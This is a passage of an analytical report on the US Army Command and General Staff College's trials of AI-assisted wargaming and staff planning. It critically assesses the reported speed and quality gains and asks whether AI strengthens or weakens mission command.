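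The college also teaches students to look for information that does not fit their expectations. In *The Impact of Exceptional Information (Part Two)*, Honorato and McConnell describe twelve hours of lessons on critical and creative thinking, including two hours on recognising surprising facts. They warn that statistics and AI tend to smooth over outliers, which matter most when a situation is changing.

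Olson and Yanikov give no times or error rates for the student tools, so their article makes an argument but doesn't test it. The line between repetitive and creative work is also less clear than they suggest, because officers come to understand a plan partly through the tedious work. Their condition that students first do the work by hand partly addresses this problem, but they do not say how many times a student should do so before handing it over.

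### The wargame of 12 November 2025

The college's best-known trial took place a few weeks before that article appeared. Two instructors and four students who worked on it, including Williams and Joyce, describe it in *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, published in Small Wars Journal. The players were 32 officers in two staff groups of 16, including some from allied and partner countries. They acted as the staff of a joint task force in the Indo-Pacific that had to break through an enemy's long-range defences and reopen sea routes. The groups spent three days developing courses of action (COAs), then wargamed them with AI.

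The set-up had five components.

| Component | What it contained | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent on Vantage, an Army data platform | The scenario, joint manuals, handbooks on the enemy and tables of missile hit probabilities | A general model does not know the scenario and may invent figures |
| Map grid | A letter and number for each area | Language models handle geography poorly |
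| Synchronization matrix in Excel | A first column in fixed form: phase, grid, unit, task and purpose | An agent can misread loosely written plans |
| Tested prompts and templates | Standard requests, and layouts for answers such as damage tables | Answers otherwise vary from turn to turn |
| Shared Google Drive | One set of files open to every player | Foreign officers need access, and groups can end up with different versions |

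*US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) reports that a small team of students and instructors built the agent in a little over a week at no extra cost. They could draw on earlier versions, which had lost track of the scenario or favoured the friendly side too much. The agent's context window held 128,000 tokens, or about half a million characters. This was probably too small for the scenario and all the manuals together, so the agent also relied on retrieval. Students had two hours of training in writing prompts and overruling the agent's answers.

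Each turn went as follows:

1. The staff sections entered their units' tasks, purposes and locations in the matrix.
2. An operator sent those rows to the agent with a short prompt and the questions the commander most needed answered.
3. The agent returned 800 to 1,200 words. These covered what had happened, losses, new positions, remaining supplies and what intelligence had discovered, and suggested new questions for the commander.
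4. The officers met for 60 to 90 seconds to check the result. They could ask the agent to explain or recalculate, and they corrected figures that looked wrong.
5. They entered their next moves and began again.

A turn took 15 to 25 minutes, and the check took 60 to 90 seconds. At Zheng and Meister's reading rates, the answer's 800 to 1,200 words take one and a half to three and a half minutes to read, so the officers must have read it beforehand or only skimmed it. Williams and colleagues also count 100 to 200 pieces of data per turn. If 16 officers divided these evenly among themselves, each item would get 5 to 14 seconds, which is enough to spot an absurd figure but seldom enough to trace a plausible one to its source.

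The officers caught important errors. They raised the enemy's lethality when the agent underestimated how many missiles would arrive at once. They also stopped supply units from moving without orders, compared losses with the missile tables, and reloaded the background when the conversation exceeded the context window. When the agent's losses were wrong, they usually favored the officers' own side. Without the corrections, the wargame would have made a weak plan look safer than it was.

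In the sixth turn, the agent found a serious fuel shortfall at a staging base that the officers had missed. Williams and colleagues credit its ability to track consumption across contested sea routes in more detail than people can manage under time pressure. They do not say whether anyone recalculated the shortfall, but such a warning is easy to check. If a base holds 900,000 litres, burns 200,000 a day and receives 140,000 a day, it runs dry in 15 days. A false alarm would do little harm, so software is well suited to this task even if it is sometimes wrong.

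### How much faster was it?

Williams and colleagues report nine full turns and part of a tenth in under three hours with AI. Groups without AI completed one or two in the same time. The college calls this a fivefold gain, presumably by dividing nine turns by two and rounding up from 4.5.

The nine turns are a total for the two groups with AI. If the groups played separately, each averaged 4.5 turns, 2.25 to 4.5 times as many as a group without AI. If they played one game together, nine is the right number to compare, but 32 officers played those turns. Assuming the other groups had 16 officers each, the groups with AI still played 2.25 to 4.5 times as many turns per officer. The times fit a single game, since nine 20-minute turns played one after another take three hours.

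The baseline is also uncertain. Hauck compares the nine turns with an average of about two per exercise day, while Williams and colleagues compare them with two in three hours. If an exercise day contains more than three hours of play, the gain per hour was larger than their comparison implies. Any of these gains would help a staff that might otherwise skip the wargame, but the evidence does not establish a fivefold gain.

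The claims about quality have less support. The officers with AI reportedly identified 40% more risks and branches, which are alternative plans in case events don't go as expected. Williams and colleagues do not give the counts or explain who decided what qualified. The extra turns alone might explain the difference. If a group without AI found ten risks in two turns, a group with AI that found 40% more, or 14, in 4.5 turns would have found fewer per turn. The additional risks identified would still help the commander, but the benefit would come from playing more turns, which any faster method would allow.

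Unnamed senior observers judged the final plans comparable to those of an experienced theatre headquarters. Williams and colleagues do not report that the observers were unaware of which groups had used AI, or that students were assigned to the groups at random. They had built the system or taught with it, and they argue in the article for its adoption across the college. The results may still be correct, but the groups may have differed in ability, preparation or enthusiasm, and nobody can separate those effects from the software's.

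The college could run a much better test than most institutions because a class of 951 makes about 59 groups of 16. It could give every group the same scenario, choose half at random to use AI, and hide a few flaws in the plan, such as a fuel shortage or two brigades assigned to the same road. Graders who did not know which groups had used AI could then count the flaws each group found and the false ones it reported.

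### Nine turns or nine hundred

Williams and colleagues also write that the agent ran hundreds of "monte carlo" iterations within each turn, making nine turns equivalent to 900 played by hand. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats a chance event many times and counts the outcomes. If a ship fires eight missiles, each with a 25% chance of hitting, the average is two hits. But all eight miss in about ten runs out of 100, and a commander who sees only the average would not know that.

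A language model can describe such a simulation without running one. It might write that losses averaged 25% with a standard deviation of 5%, because reports of simulations usually contain sentences like that. Williams and colleagues do not say whether their agent used a separate program for the calculations.

The distinction matters because language models are poor at generating random numbers on their own. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for 1,000 random numbers from each of 15 probability distributions. When the models produced all the numbers in one answer, the median model passed a statistical test on 7% of the distributions. When they produced each number in a separate request, ten of the 11 models failed on every distribution. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so they were about as recent as those the college could have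 used.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports similar failures, but found that strong models could generate fairly good random numbers by using tools or working through a random-number algorithm. It also warns about the seed, the number from which such an algorithm starts. If 100 simulations use the same seed, they all give the same result. The college could settle the question by publishing the agent's code and logs.

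The officers played nine turns. In each turn of a wargame, people choose what to do after seeing what the enemy did. Repeating one turn 100 times shows how much luck could change the result of one set of choices, which is worth knowing. But even real iterations would not be extra turns, because nobody makes a new choice in them.

### Related games and the search for a replication

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The Defense.info article *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* repeats the college's claims and recommendations without testing them. According to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), NATO held its first AI-enabled wargame in Norway on 28 November 2025 to find out whether people and AI could work together in wargames. This was a different game, and it neither confirms nor contradicts the college's figures.

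Williams and colleagues think a motivated staff could adopt their method after three to five days of preparation, and cite the Army War College's progress with a wargame built on language models as evidence. According to War Room (2026), the War College's online journal, faculty in that game issue the orders and intelligence reports and receive the students' briefings, while a language model helps with the summaries that reveal enemy units. That is a more limited job than deciding what happens in each battle, so the War College's experience is weak evidence that other staffs could copy the Leavenworth method.

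Other War College games went less well. In July 2025 the Donovan system proposed a plan that ignored resource limits, and a team accepted it. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the players took half an hour to notice the problem. At Leavenworth, the software flagged a shortage before the players noticed it, but it had a different task. The Vantage agent tracked supplies through a plan that people had written, and it had tables to consult, whereas Donovan had to propose a plan.

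The ability to change the software also made a difference. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a game in May 2025 that exposed Donovan's unreliable arithmetic. The programme that paid for Donovan's licences could not pay its maker to fix this, so its performance did not improve. The Leavenworth team, by contrast, could add a map grid or a missile table themselves. This is a solid argument for teaching officers to build and adjust their own tools, whether or not the fivefold figure is correct.

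### How much to tell the referee

In February 2026 an instructor and two students at the college, Weist, Kepley and Musgrove, published a second method, for wargaming a land battle within the military decision-making process (MDMP). In their Small Wars Journal article, *Accelerating Decision-Making*, they asked how a staff should brief an AI agent that acts as referee. They used a model comparable to GPT-4.1 with a context window of a million tokens, nearly eight times the size of the November game's. They converted manuals, the operation order and handbooks on both sides into structured text that the agent could search.

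For the first COA, they described every friendly action in detail. The results kept favouring friendly forces, and the staff often had to intervene. For the second COA, they ran two agents side by side, one with the same detailed prompt and one told only the main effort and key tasks. They found the results from the agent with less detail far more realistic and concluded that too much detail constrained the other agent's reasoning.

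A simpler explanation for the bias may be that a long list of friendly actions, with little about the enemy, gave the model far more text about one side's strengths. Describing both sides in equal detail would show which explanation is right. The finding also seems to conflict with the November game, whose organisers considered a structured matrix of friendly tasks essential. Both could be correct if a fixed format helps and too much detail harms, but neither team tested format and detail separately.

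In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to hold in place an enemy force of more than five companies. The agent's result left the battalion with 75% of its combat power and the enemy with 40%, which the staff thought too good to be true. When they asked why, the agent cited the aircraft and artillery supporting the attack. The staff had tacitly assumed that this support would have little effect. They then reran the turn with weaker support.

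| Close air support | Artillery | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The reruns show that the agent's results moved in a sensible direction, but they do not prove its logic sound, as Weist, Kepley and Musgrove think they do. A model that simply lowered its estimate whenever support got worse would produce the same pattern, even if all four figures were far too high. The staff apparently ran each version once, so some of the five-point differences might be random variation. Comparing the results with real battles or an established combat simulation would test accuracy, and running the same turn ten times would test consistency.

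They also relied on human judgement only when it suited the method. They preferred the short prompt because of the staff's sense of realism, yet in the third turn they concluded that the same sense had misled them. Still, whether or not 75% was the right number, the conversation exposed a hidden assumption, and the staff could then decide what support to plan for.

### Two students against fourteen

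Weist and Kepley then compared people and software on mission analysis, the second step of the MDMP. They report in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that 14 students worked mostly by hand while two others built AI agents for the same task. One agent covered the whole staff's work, one specialised in intelligence, one combined their results, and a fourth wrote the briefing. The larger group took about five hours and the pair took two, half of which they spent setting up the agents.

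The pair finished three hours sooner and used four person-hours, against 70 for the 14 officers who worked for five hours. But only two officers had worked through the mission, so the rest of a real staff would need time to read and question the result before they could plan from it.

Weist and Kepley report that the AI briefing was rated 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that depended on graphics. The intelligence section scored only 30%, because the agents described maps and diagrams but could not draw them. Some risk assessments were missing because nobody had asked for them in the instructions. The scale treats an exact match with the human briefing as perfect, so the score could not reflect anything the software did better, such as its mission statement, which Weist and Kepley thought was clearer than the students'. They do not say who did the rating, and one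 comparison between two teams cannot separate the effect of the tools from that of the people using them.

### A corps headquarters made of software

A division staff cannot practise properly without a corps headquarters above it to send orders, answer questions and report what neighbouring units are doing. Few units can borrow a real corps for two weeks. Weist's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an exercise in which AI filled most of this role for 61 students, who acted as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division and whose task included a river crossing under threat. One medical service officer, with little experience of targeting or intelligence collection, staffed the cell that played the corps.

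The officer worked with an agent on Vantage that could search two sets of structured text. One held the division's plans, briefings and current estimates. The other covered the corps's view and included intelligence and operations summaries from earlier years. Each day the agent produced updates on three divisions, estimates of damage to the enemy and new problems for the staff. When the organisers put a neighbouring division 12 hours behind schedule, the agent raised two new intelligence questions about the gap that might open between the divisions. It also invented a mass migration that caused unrest behind the front.

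The exercise shows that one person with AI can keep a large staff busy with connected events. Invented details are also less dangerous in training than in war, because a fictional corps can add a migration to the scenario without misleading anyone about real events. But Weist reports no measure of whether the students learned more or planned better than earlier classes. The officer supervising the agent was not an expert in the subjects on which it gave guidance, so errors in those subjects were the hardest to catch. If the agent's damage estimates were unrealistic, the students may have learned to expect too much of their weapons.

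Weist treats the longer output as an achievement. Summaries that had been three pages at most now averaged 20. At 500 words a page, a 20-page summary takes roughly 20 to 30 minutes to read, compared with about three to five minutes for three pages, and every staff section has to find that time. If Matei and Reed are right about information overload, orders and intelligence sent down to a busy headquarters should get shorter.

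By the third day, the staff had fed the agent's summaries back into it, and it was forecasting the enemy's order of march and likely objectives five days ahead. Weist calls this the most significant discovery of the exercise. It is weak evidence that the agent could forecast a real enemy's actions, because the agent was also writing much of the information about the imaginary one. Feeding summaries back in makes the story more consistent, but the agent can then treat something it made up earlier as established fact. Weist also warns that such exercises may yield "voluminous but shallow products" unless people check them closely.

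### Arguing with a commercial model

In a fourth trial, a student group with no intelligence officer had to work out during an exercise which of five plans the enemy was following. Noll and McConnell (2026), in *Designing AI Integration*, describe how the group used the commercial model Claude with unclassified material. The trial was mainly about process, and they cite the chess champion Garry Kasparov's view that a good process can beat a stronger player or machine.

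The students first wrote instruction files, which Anthropic calls skills, for five staff products, including a plan for collecting intelligence and an estimate of the enemy. They loaded the scenario documents and told Claude to cite its sources and to stop and ask when information was missing or contradictory. During the exercise, they entered 40 scripted reports word for word. After each one, Claude wrote an assessment of how it changed the picture, and about every ten reports Claude updated a spreadsheet for the students to debate.

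By the end, Claude put the chance of an envelopment, a move around the defenders' flank, at 60–65%. It put a second plan, a breakthrough on another route, at 30–35% and the remaining three at under 5%. The students disagreed with Claude about the second plan because they gave more weight to the heavy bridging equipment the enemy had moved to that route. They could have told Claude to give the equipment more weight, but they chose to keep its estimate as a dissenting view and see whose view later reports supported.

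A modestly different judgement would have changed the conclusion. Claude's figures put the odds at nearly two to one in favour of the envelopment. By Bayes' rule, a student who thought the bridging equipment was twice as strong a sign of the breakthrough as Claude did would have rated the two plans about equally likely. A commander might then have kept reserves ready for both.

Noll and McConnell do not report which plan the exercise's designers had chosen for the enemy, so the trial cannot show whether Claude's or the students' assessment of the bridges was better. The trial had no comparison group, and nobody tested the claim that the debate improved the students' critical thinking. Its design is still worth copying because the students kept their own estimate beside Claude's and could see exactly where the two differed and which piece of evidence caused the difference. Noll and McConnell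 are now working on a larger version in which one agent acts as chief of staff and assigns planning tasks to eight others.

### What the college now teaches

Williams and colleagues wanted AI-enabled wargaming to become the default in every planning exercise at the college from the 2026–27 academic year. The college has announced more modest changes, which concern skills and software.

Hauck (2026) reports in *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* that 130 students took a new 48-hour elective called AI Basics in spring 2026. Nearly two thirds had little or no experience of using AI in operations. They learned how language models work, then each built an agent for a problem in their next unit. Some of the first lessons are moving into the common core that all students take. Joyce expects the number of students who leave with AI skills to nearly triple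 the following year. That would be close to 390, or about two fifths of a class the size of 2026's.

The college also plans to teach the Maven Smart System in the core course for majors, at SAMS and at the school for future commanders, so that graduates know the software their units use. Instructors from several organisations trained on it for a week in February 2026 (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). SAMS had already tried a multi-day module on the practical use of AI, and its article in the spring 2026 *Foundation News* was about preventing AI-driven groupthink.

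Officers who study remotely are also getting a new course. *Driving PME Transformation for the Total Force* (Brushwood, 2026) describes a common core that uses AI and digital platforms and takes 12 months, a third of the previous time. The course began enrolling students in April 2026.

If the college adopted AI wargaming as the default, it would have to decide when students learn to wargame without it. Olson and Yanikov want the process taught first, and Wilcox and Metcalf also want planners to think a problem through before they consult a model. One manual wargame early in the year would meet this condition. It would take about a day and give each group its own result to compare with the later AI games.

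## Whether AI strengthens mission command

The trials at Leavenworth tested whether AI helps a staff plan, but none measured whether it helps subordinates decide for themselves, which is the purpose of mission command. Army leaders mostly discuss how AI helps commanders. Lacdan (2026), in *LANPAC 2026*, quotes retired Lieutenant General Neil Thurgood, who told a symposium in Honolulu that AI should help commanders make better and more timely decisions, and should not replace them. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2* similarly presents NGC2 as a way for commanders to decide better and faster. Commanders could gain these benefits even in an army that directed every platoon from the top, so AI strengthens mission command only if subordinates decide more for themselves or decide better.

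### The argument in four steps

The fullest case for AI combines the work of several writers:

1. **Too much information slows commanders down.** Matei and Reed write that older command structures buckle under excess data, which causes delay, indecision and dependence on higher headquarters.
2. **AI can filter the information and share the useful part.** This is the job of Matei and Reed's condensation and distillation. Colonel Adam Ropelewski, in the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), quotes a 2021 Army concept that expects AI to reduce the mental load on commanders and staffs.
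3. **Subordinates then understand the situation and the intent better.** Jensen and Kwon want the Army to record exercises and decisions as a "living inventory" of shared examples, so that a short statement of intent means the same thing to everyone, including the software.
4. **Subordinates can therefore act on their own initiative sooner.** Matei and Reed expect shorter orders and more autonomy at the front. Jensen and Kwon imagine an infantry company in 2028 whose platoon leaders refine the software's suggestions and quickly issue their own orders.

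The evidence gets weaker with each step. Research on information overload supports step 1, though not for brigade staffs in particular. Ukraine's DELTA supports step 2, but Matei and Reed give no error rates for it. Steps 3 and 4 are supported only by argument. Jensen and Kwon's company is fictional, and so is Matei and Reed's Ukrainian captain. The West Point students measured speed in their simulation, but not whether a junior officer had more say.

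The argument also has a gap between steps 3 and 4. Suppose a captain knows 60% of what matters about a fight and the colonel knows 20%. If AI raises these figures to 80% and 75%, both officers are better informed, but the colonel has lost most of the reason to leave the decision to the captain. The case for delegation depends partly on how much more the subordinate knows than the superior, and a shared picture narrows that difference.

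Whether AI strengthens mission command also depends on how the term is defined. Jensen and Kwon describe its orders as "centralized planning, decentralized execution". By that definition, software that wrote every unit's plan at headquarters would still count as mission command. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, objects that the definition leaves the idea rather empty, since even Russian commanders leave the execution to others. It argues that only the intent should come from the top.

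The U.S. Army treats the question as unsettled. Its Transformation and Training Command has published a list of research topics that includes what risks AI creates for trust between senior and subordinate commanders, and whether it improves or degrades disciplined initiative. The list also summarises student papers that reach opposite conclusions. Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald argues that a common picture lets subordinates act independently while staying informed. Captain Stephanie Albanese warns that once senior commanders have the same live information as their subordinates, armies may sacrifice mission command for speed and efficiency.

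### Senior officers who watch the fight

The most common objection is that live data encourages micromanagement. *Data Defeat* (Culbreth, 2026) describes how this might happen to a company commander. A brigade headquarters has about 150 staff to interpret its maps and video. The company commander may have much the same feeds on one tablet in a basement under artillery fire, but lacks the people to interpret them. The commander's team is an executive officer who is busy with supplies, a first sergeant who is moving casualties, and a radio operator.

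The brigade can also type instructions straight into the company's devices. Culbreth fears that senior officers who watch a squad's fight in real time will feel present and become "general squad leaders". As a warning, he cites the French army of 1940, whose "methodical battle" relied on central control at every level and coped badly when events moved quickly. Major Salvatore Corrado's thesis, also on the Army's list, describes how senior officers intervene when they see on a screen that a junior commander has departed slightly from what they expect, and how, after enough interventions, the junior commander stops making independent decisions.

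The worry that technology encourages micromanagement predates language models. *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (The Strategy Bridge, 2019) argued that the Army's preference for technology and efficiency was already pulling it towards control. Radios and cameras are enough to cause micromanagement, so it is fair to ask what AI adds to the problem.

One answer is that AI may remove a limit on supervision that has protected junior officers' freedom to act. If a division has 40 companies, a general needs three hours and 20 minutes to watch five minutes of video from each, so most companies are left alone most of the time. If software picks out the three companies in most trouble, the general needs only 15 minutes. The general can then intervene in every fight that seems to be going wrong, which is often where the officer on the spot most needs freedom to improvise.

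Culbreth, who develops AI decision tools for tactical commanders, thinks software can also help. It could hide a neighbouring sector's drone feed until something there threatens the company, such as enemy armour or a failed attack, and then send a short alert. He wants the Army to test how many channels and decisions a system imposes on a company commander, as well as how fast it moves data. A system might cut the time from detection to firing from ten minutes to 30 seconds but still slow the company down because its commander has to follow six chats and three video feeds.

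Culbreth also wants the software's permissions to match the level of control the Army says it wants. Those limits would restrain headquarters, which Matei and Reed's scheme does not do. They would need an exception for emergencies, so that a colonel who sees two friendly units about to fire on each other can intervene. Culbreth gives no measurements to support his argument, but an army could easily collect some. NGC2 could log every order that skips a level of command, and trainers could compare the count with that of a division using the older systems.

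### When everyone sees the same recommendation

AI can weaken a subordinate's judgement even if no senior officer interferes. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* points out that people may keep the authority to decide while the software's ranking and framing of information partly determine what they choose. A captain is under more pressure to accept the software's recommendation if a colonel can see it too, because the captain may have to explain rejecting it.

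Suppose a captain's own plan has a 70% chance of success and the software's plan has a 60% chance. Failure would do the captain's career 10 units of harm after ignoring the software, but only 2 after following it. The expected harm is then 0.3 × 10 = 3 units for the captain's plan and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the software's. A captain who thinks mainly of self-protection will follow the software, even though its plan is more likely to fail. The numbers are invented, but the incentive exists wherever superiors punish failure more harshly when an officer has ignored the recommendation than when the officer has followed it.

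The Army War College game in which a team accepted Donovan's flawed plan offers a little evidence of such deference. Wilcox and Metcalf report that one player defended the plan even after the players had recognised the flaw, saying, "The machine said it was okay." One remark in one game cannot show how common this is. The players were also equals, so the game did not test what happens when a superior has seen the same advice.

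Trust between people may suffer as well. Commanders learn whom to trust partly by watching subordinates make decisions. A commander learns less about a lieutenant from a good decision that software recommended than from one the lieutenant made unaided. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* adds that subordinates have little basis for confidence in an order when nobody can explain the software behind it. Commanders could counter both problems by running some exercises without the software and giving their own reasons for an order. These claims about trust are plausible, but they too rest on argument.

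### Better control and weaker command

Wilcox and Metcalf object more broadly that an army which concentrates on perfecting the science of control with AI will let the art of command decline. They fear that officers who routinely hand their thinking to a machine will lose the judgement they have built over a career.

Wilcox and Metcalf also stress ownership. Good staff officers treat a problem as their own because their advice affects the commander's decision and soldiers' lives. An officer who has only read the software's plan may be unable to defend it or to see when it has stopped working. Wilcox and Metcalf therefore advise staffs to stop using AI whenever they begin to lose their grasp of the plan. But officers may not notice when this happens, so requiring regular sessions without the software would be safer.

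Some of the examples come from the historian Lawrence Freedman. A subordinate may seize an opportunity that replaces the operation's original goal, or one that needs reserves from a neighbouring unit. Software can work out whether the reserves would arrive in time, but the commander still has to decide whether the new goal is worth more than the old one and whether the neighbouring unit can bear the risk.

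Many in the Army share part of this view. Shackelford and Lilly want leaders to remain the "fulcrum" of command and control, and Major General Denise McPhail told the Honolulu symposium that soldiers must do the critical thinking and "can't be over-reliant" on AI. But Wilcox and Metcalf call their own wargaming evidence anecdotal, and it covers single exercises, while the decline they predict would take years. The opposite could also happen. If software does the routine calculations, commanders could spend the hours saved with their subordinates. The outcome depends largely on whether an army protects those hours or fills them with more planning.

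### What if a machine could know everything?

The most fundamental objection is that AI might make mission command unnecessary. The Army delegates partly because no headquarters can know or decide everything in a battle. If a machine could follow every unit and direct each one well, that reason for delegating would disappear.

The Defence Horizon article quotes an earlier version of this prediction by Robert Bateman, who wrote in the magazine *ARMOR* in 1996 that mission command "will have died with the last non-digital company command". Mission command is still doctrine thirty years later. But the networks of the 1990s mostly carried information and left people to interpret it, so their failure to end mission command is weak evidence of what AI will do.

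Hill and Niemi (2017) argue in *The Trouble with Mission Command* that understanding of the situation is the rarest quality in command, and that mission command starts with a bias towards decentralised decisions without teaching officers how to work out where control should lie. This strengthens the objection, because if control belongs with whoever understands the situation best, and one day that is a machine at corps headquarters, officers would need some other reason to keep control themselves.

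Broken communications are one such reason. Suppose a battalion needs five exchanges with headquarters during an attack, and jamming leaves each with an 80% chance of getting through. The chance that all five get through is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. A battalion that can work from the commander's intent doesn't need those exchanges. Culbreth notes that the Army's manual makes the same case for mission orders.

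Supporters of central control could respond by proposing to give each unit a copy of the same software and the same intent. The copies might then make compatible decisions without communicating, much as Moltke's officers did because they had trained alike. Command would be decentralised, but the initiative would belong to the software rather than the officers. The copies would also have the same weaknesses.

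This matters most against an enemy who uses deception. Suppose three battalions each have a 30% chance of mistaking a decoy column for a real one. If they judge independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.3³, or about 3%. If they all rely on one system with the same error rate, that chance is 30%. The average number of battalions fooled is 0.9 either way, but with independent judgement there is a 97% chance that at least one will doubt the column and can warn the others. Officers who train together and look at the same feeds are not fully independent either, so the real advantage would be smaller.

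Local knowledge is another reason to delegate. A lieutenant may know that a sergeant has stopped sleeping, or that the people of a village left overnight. Software could use such facts if somebody recorded them, but soldiers under fire have more urgent tasks. Better sensors will probably weaken this argument over time.

Morale might justify delegation even if the machine's knowledge were perfect. Wilcox and Metcalf, drawing on the sociologist Anthony King, say that good commanders "love" their units and sense what they can ask of them. Boyd described German mission command as a kind of contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and gets wide freedom in choosing how. People may work harder at a plan they have helped to make. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites Lushenko and Sparrow's finding that US military cadets were more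 willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the machines than in teams where machines gave the directions. Willingness to deploy is relevant to morale, but it does not show that human-directed teams fight better.

The weakest part of this objection is its assumption that a machine could know and direct everything. Unreliable communications, deception and the need for local knowledge are all reasons to doubt that such a machine can exist. AI has become much better at reasoning, but even perfect reasoning cannot make up for reports that never arrive. If the assumption is granted, the remaining arguments for mission command are morale and the danger of having no trained commanders if the machine fails.

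A partial version is more realistic. The Defence Horizon article proposes that commanders move between central and decentralised control during an operation. They might start with tight control, delegate as the fighting becomes more complex, and take control back for a decisive attack. Army doctrine already allows something similar for river crossings. Switching is risky because officers who have spent weeks following central instructions may be slow to act for themselves when the network fails. The article itself says an army cannot build a culture of initiative once fighting has begun.

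Control may also become centralized at a higher level than the generals intend. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) warn in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* that faster technology could concentrate command at the political or strategic level and bypass the qualified staff who now give advice.

### Central command in China and Russia

American writers often contrast their army's trust in junior leaders with Chinese practice. Ropelewski says that the People's Liberation Army wants to build AI into its command, sensor and strike networks, but governs this tightly to avoid weakening political oversight. He expects adversaries' distrust of subordinates to keep them at a disadvantage. The Defence Horizon article, however, reports that recent Chinese military thinkers favour more flexibility and local initiative, with the help of new technology. Both are brief Western summaries, and neither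 shows how Chinese commanders use AI in practice. The two accounts are compatible, since a government can want its officers to improvise in battle and still keep close control of their politics.

Ropelewski's conclusion would not follow if central AI worked well. An army that distrusts its lieutenants would gain more from software that can direct them than an army whose lieutenants already make good decisions. Trust in subordinates is therefore a lasting American advantage only if central control remains seriously flawed.

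Russia's experience suggests that AI strengthens mission command. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* describes Svod, a Russian system that combines battlefield data to help lower-level units respond faster. Military analysts link its introduction partly to Russian officers' failure to make timely decisions in individual engagements. The analyst Kateryna Bondar considers Svod less centralised than some systems Western countries have tried to build. A highly centralised army thus seems to have found that its lower-level units needed to make decisions faster. Faster software does not necessarily give junior officers more authority, though, so Svod is not evidence that Russia has adopted mission command.

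### The seven principles one by one

Hepworth and colleagues ask instead whether a machine could itself serve as the subordinate in mission command. They revise ratings from a 2020 paper by Robert Bunker for the Association of the United States Army (AUSA). A machine that can follow a mission order does not necessarily help a human captain follow one, so the table below separates the two questions. Its assessments of human commanders draw on the arguments above and the trials at Leavenworth and elsewhere.

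| Principle | Machine as subordinate: Bunker, 2020 | Machine as subordinate: Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 | Likely effect of AI on human commanders | Basis for that effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not rated | Helps with some tasks; may harm skill over time | Trials for the help; anecdote for the harm |
| Mutual trust | No | No | Unchanged or harmed | Argument alone |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense | Helps people share facts; effect on understanding unknown | System trials, for facts only |
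| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Mostly unchanged | Argument and one brigade's exercise |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Could help or harm | Exercises that point both ways |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set limits | Could help or harm | Argument alone |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | Helps estimate risk; may make people less willing to take it | Argument alone |

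The 2026 ratings are more favourable than Bunker's, but they rest on a fictional story. In it, a driverless vehicle evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander chooses a partly covered route and tells the vehicle to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour and the vehicle's message does not get through, but the vehicle goes ahead because the intent is to save the soldier. The commander approves the detour after learning of it. The story illustrates disciplined initiative well, but Hepworth and colleagues chose how it ends, so it cannot test whether a machine has such initiative.

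**Competence.** AI gives officers more chances to practise. At Leavenworth, for example, it let them play more wargame turns, but nobody measured whether they planned better afterwards. The benefit probably also depends on whether officers make the decisions themselves or mainly check the software's.

Hepworth and colleagues agree with Bunker that a machine cannot meet the principle of mutual trust, because it cannot trust the commander in return. A commander can only have confidence that the machine will work reliably. Software does not replace the shared training that builds trust between people, and constant observation by superiors could damage that trust.

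**Shared understanding.** The machine's "yes" means it can hold a working model of the mission, its goals and its limits. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far measured shared understanding only in people, mostly with questionnaires, and have not defined it for machines. NGC2 and similar systems clearly make it easier for people to share facts. To test whether they also improve understanding, trainers could ask a colonel and several captains separately what the operation is for and what would make them change the plan, then compare the answers with and without the software.

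Commanders must still write their intent themselves. The Fort Polk brigade's transcription tool may have helped preserve what the planners said, and software could check a subordinate's plan against the intent. But stating intent to a machine may turn it into detailed instructions. In the evacuation story, the commander sets a percentage for delays and a limit for the risk of detection. An experienced sergeant would probably need to be told only that the soldier must reach surgery alive and that the vehicle should stay out of sight. Officers who get used to writing for machines could start giving people equally detailed instructions.

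**Mission orders.** Faster drafting, as at Fort Polk, can leave subordinates more time to plan. But software also makes it easy to add detail, as in the 20-page summaries from Leavenworth's AI corps headquarters, and a detailed order tends to prescribe how subordinates carry out the task. A commander who uses AI to write orders may need to limit their length.

The two sides disagree most about the principle of disciplined initiative, and neither has measured it. Exercises could do so. Trainers would give the new tools to some units but not others, cut every unit's communications at the same point, and change the situation so that the plan no longer worked. They could then count how many subordinates changed the plan without waiting for permission, and how many of those changes served the commander's intent.

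**Risk acceptance.** Both papers rate machines highly here, and Hepworth and colleagues explain that a machine can calculate risk and choose a course of action. But accepting risk also involves having something to lose, and the machine does not. In the evacuation story, the wounded soldier is the one who might die. A recorded estimate can also discourage people from acting boldly, because a captain who sees "40% chance of failure" on the screen knows that an investigator may read it later. A commander can reduce this fear by stating in the order how much risk is acceptable, before the software produces a number.

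## Models of human-machine teaming in a headquarters

How much room AI leaves for human judgement depends on how a headquarters divides work between people and software. Proposed arrangements include the centaur, the minotaur and the Adaptive Staff. They are easiest to compare by who proposes an action, who checks it and who can stop it.

### In, on and out of the loop

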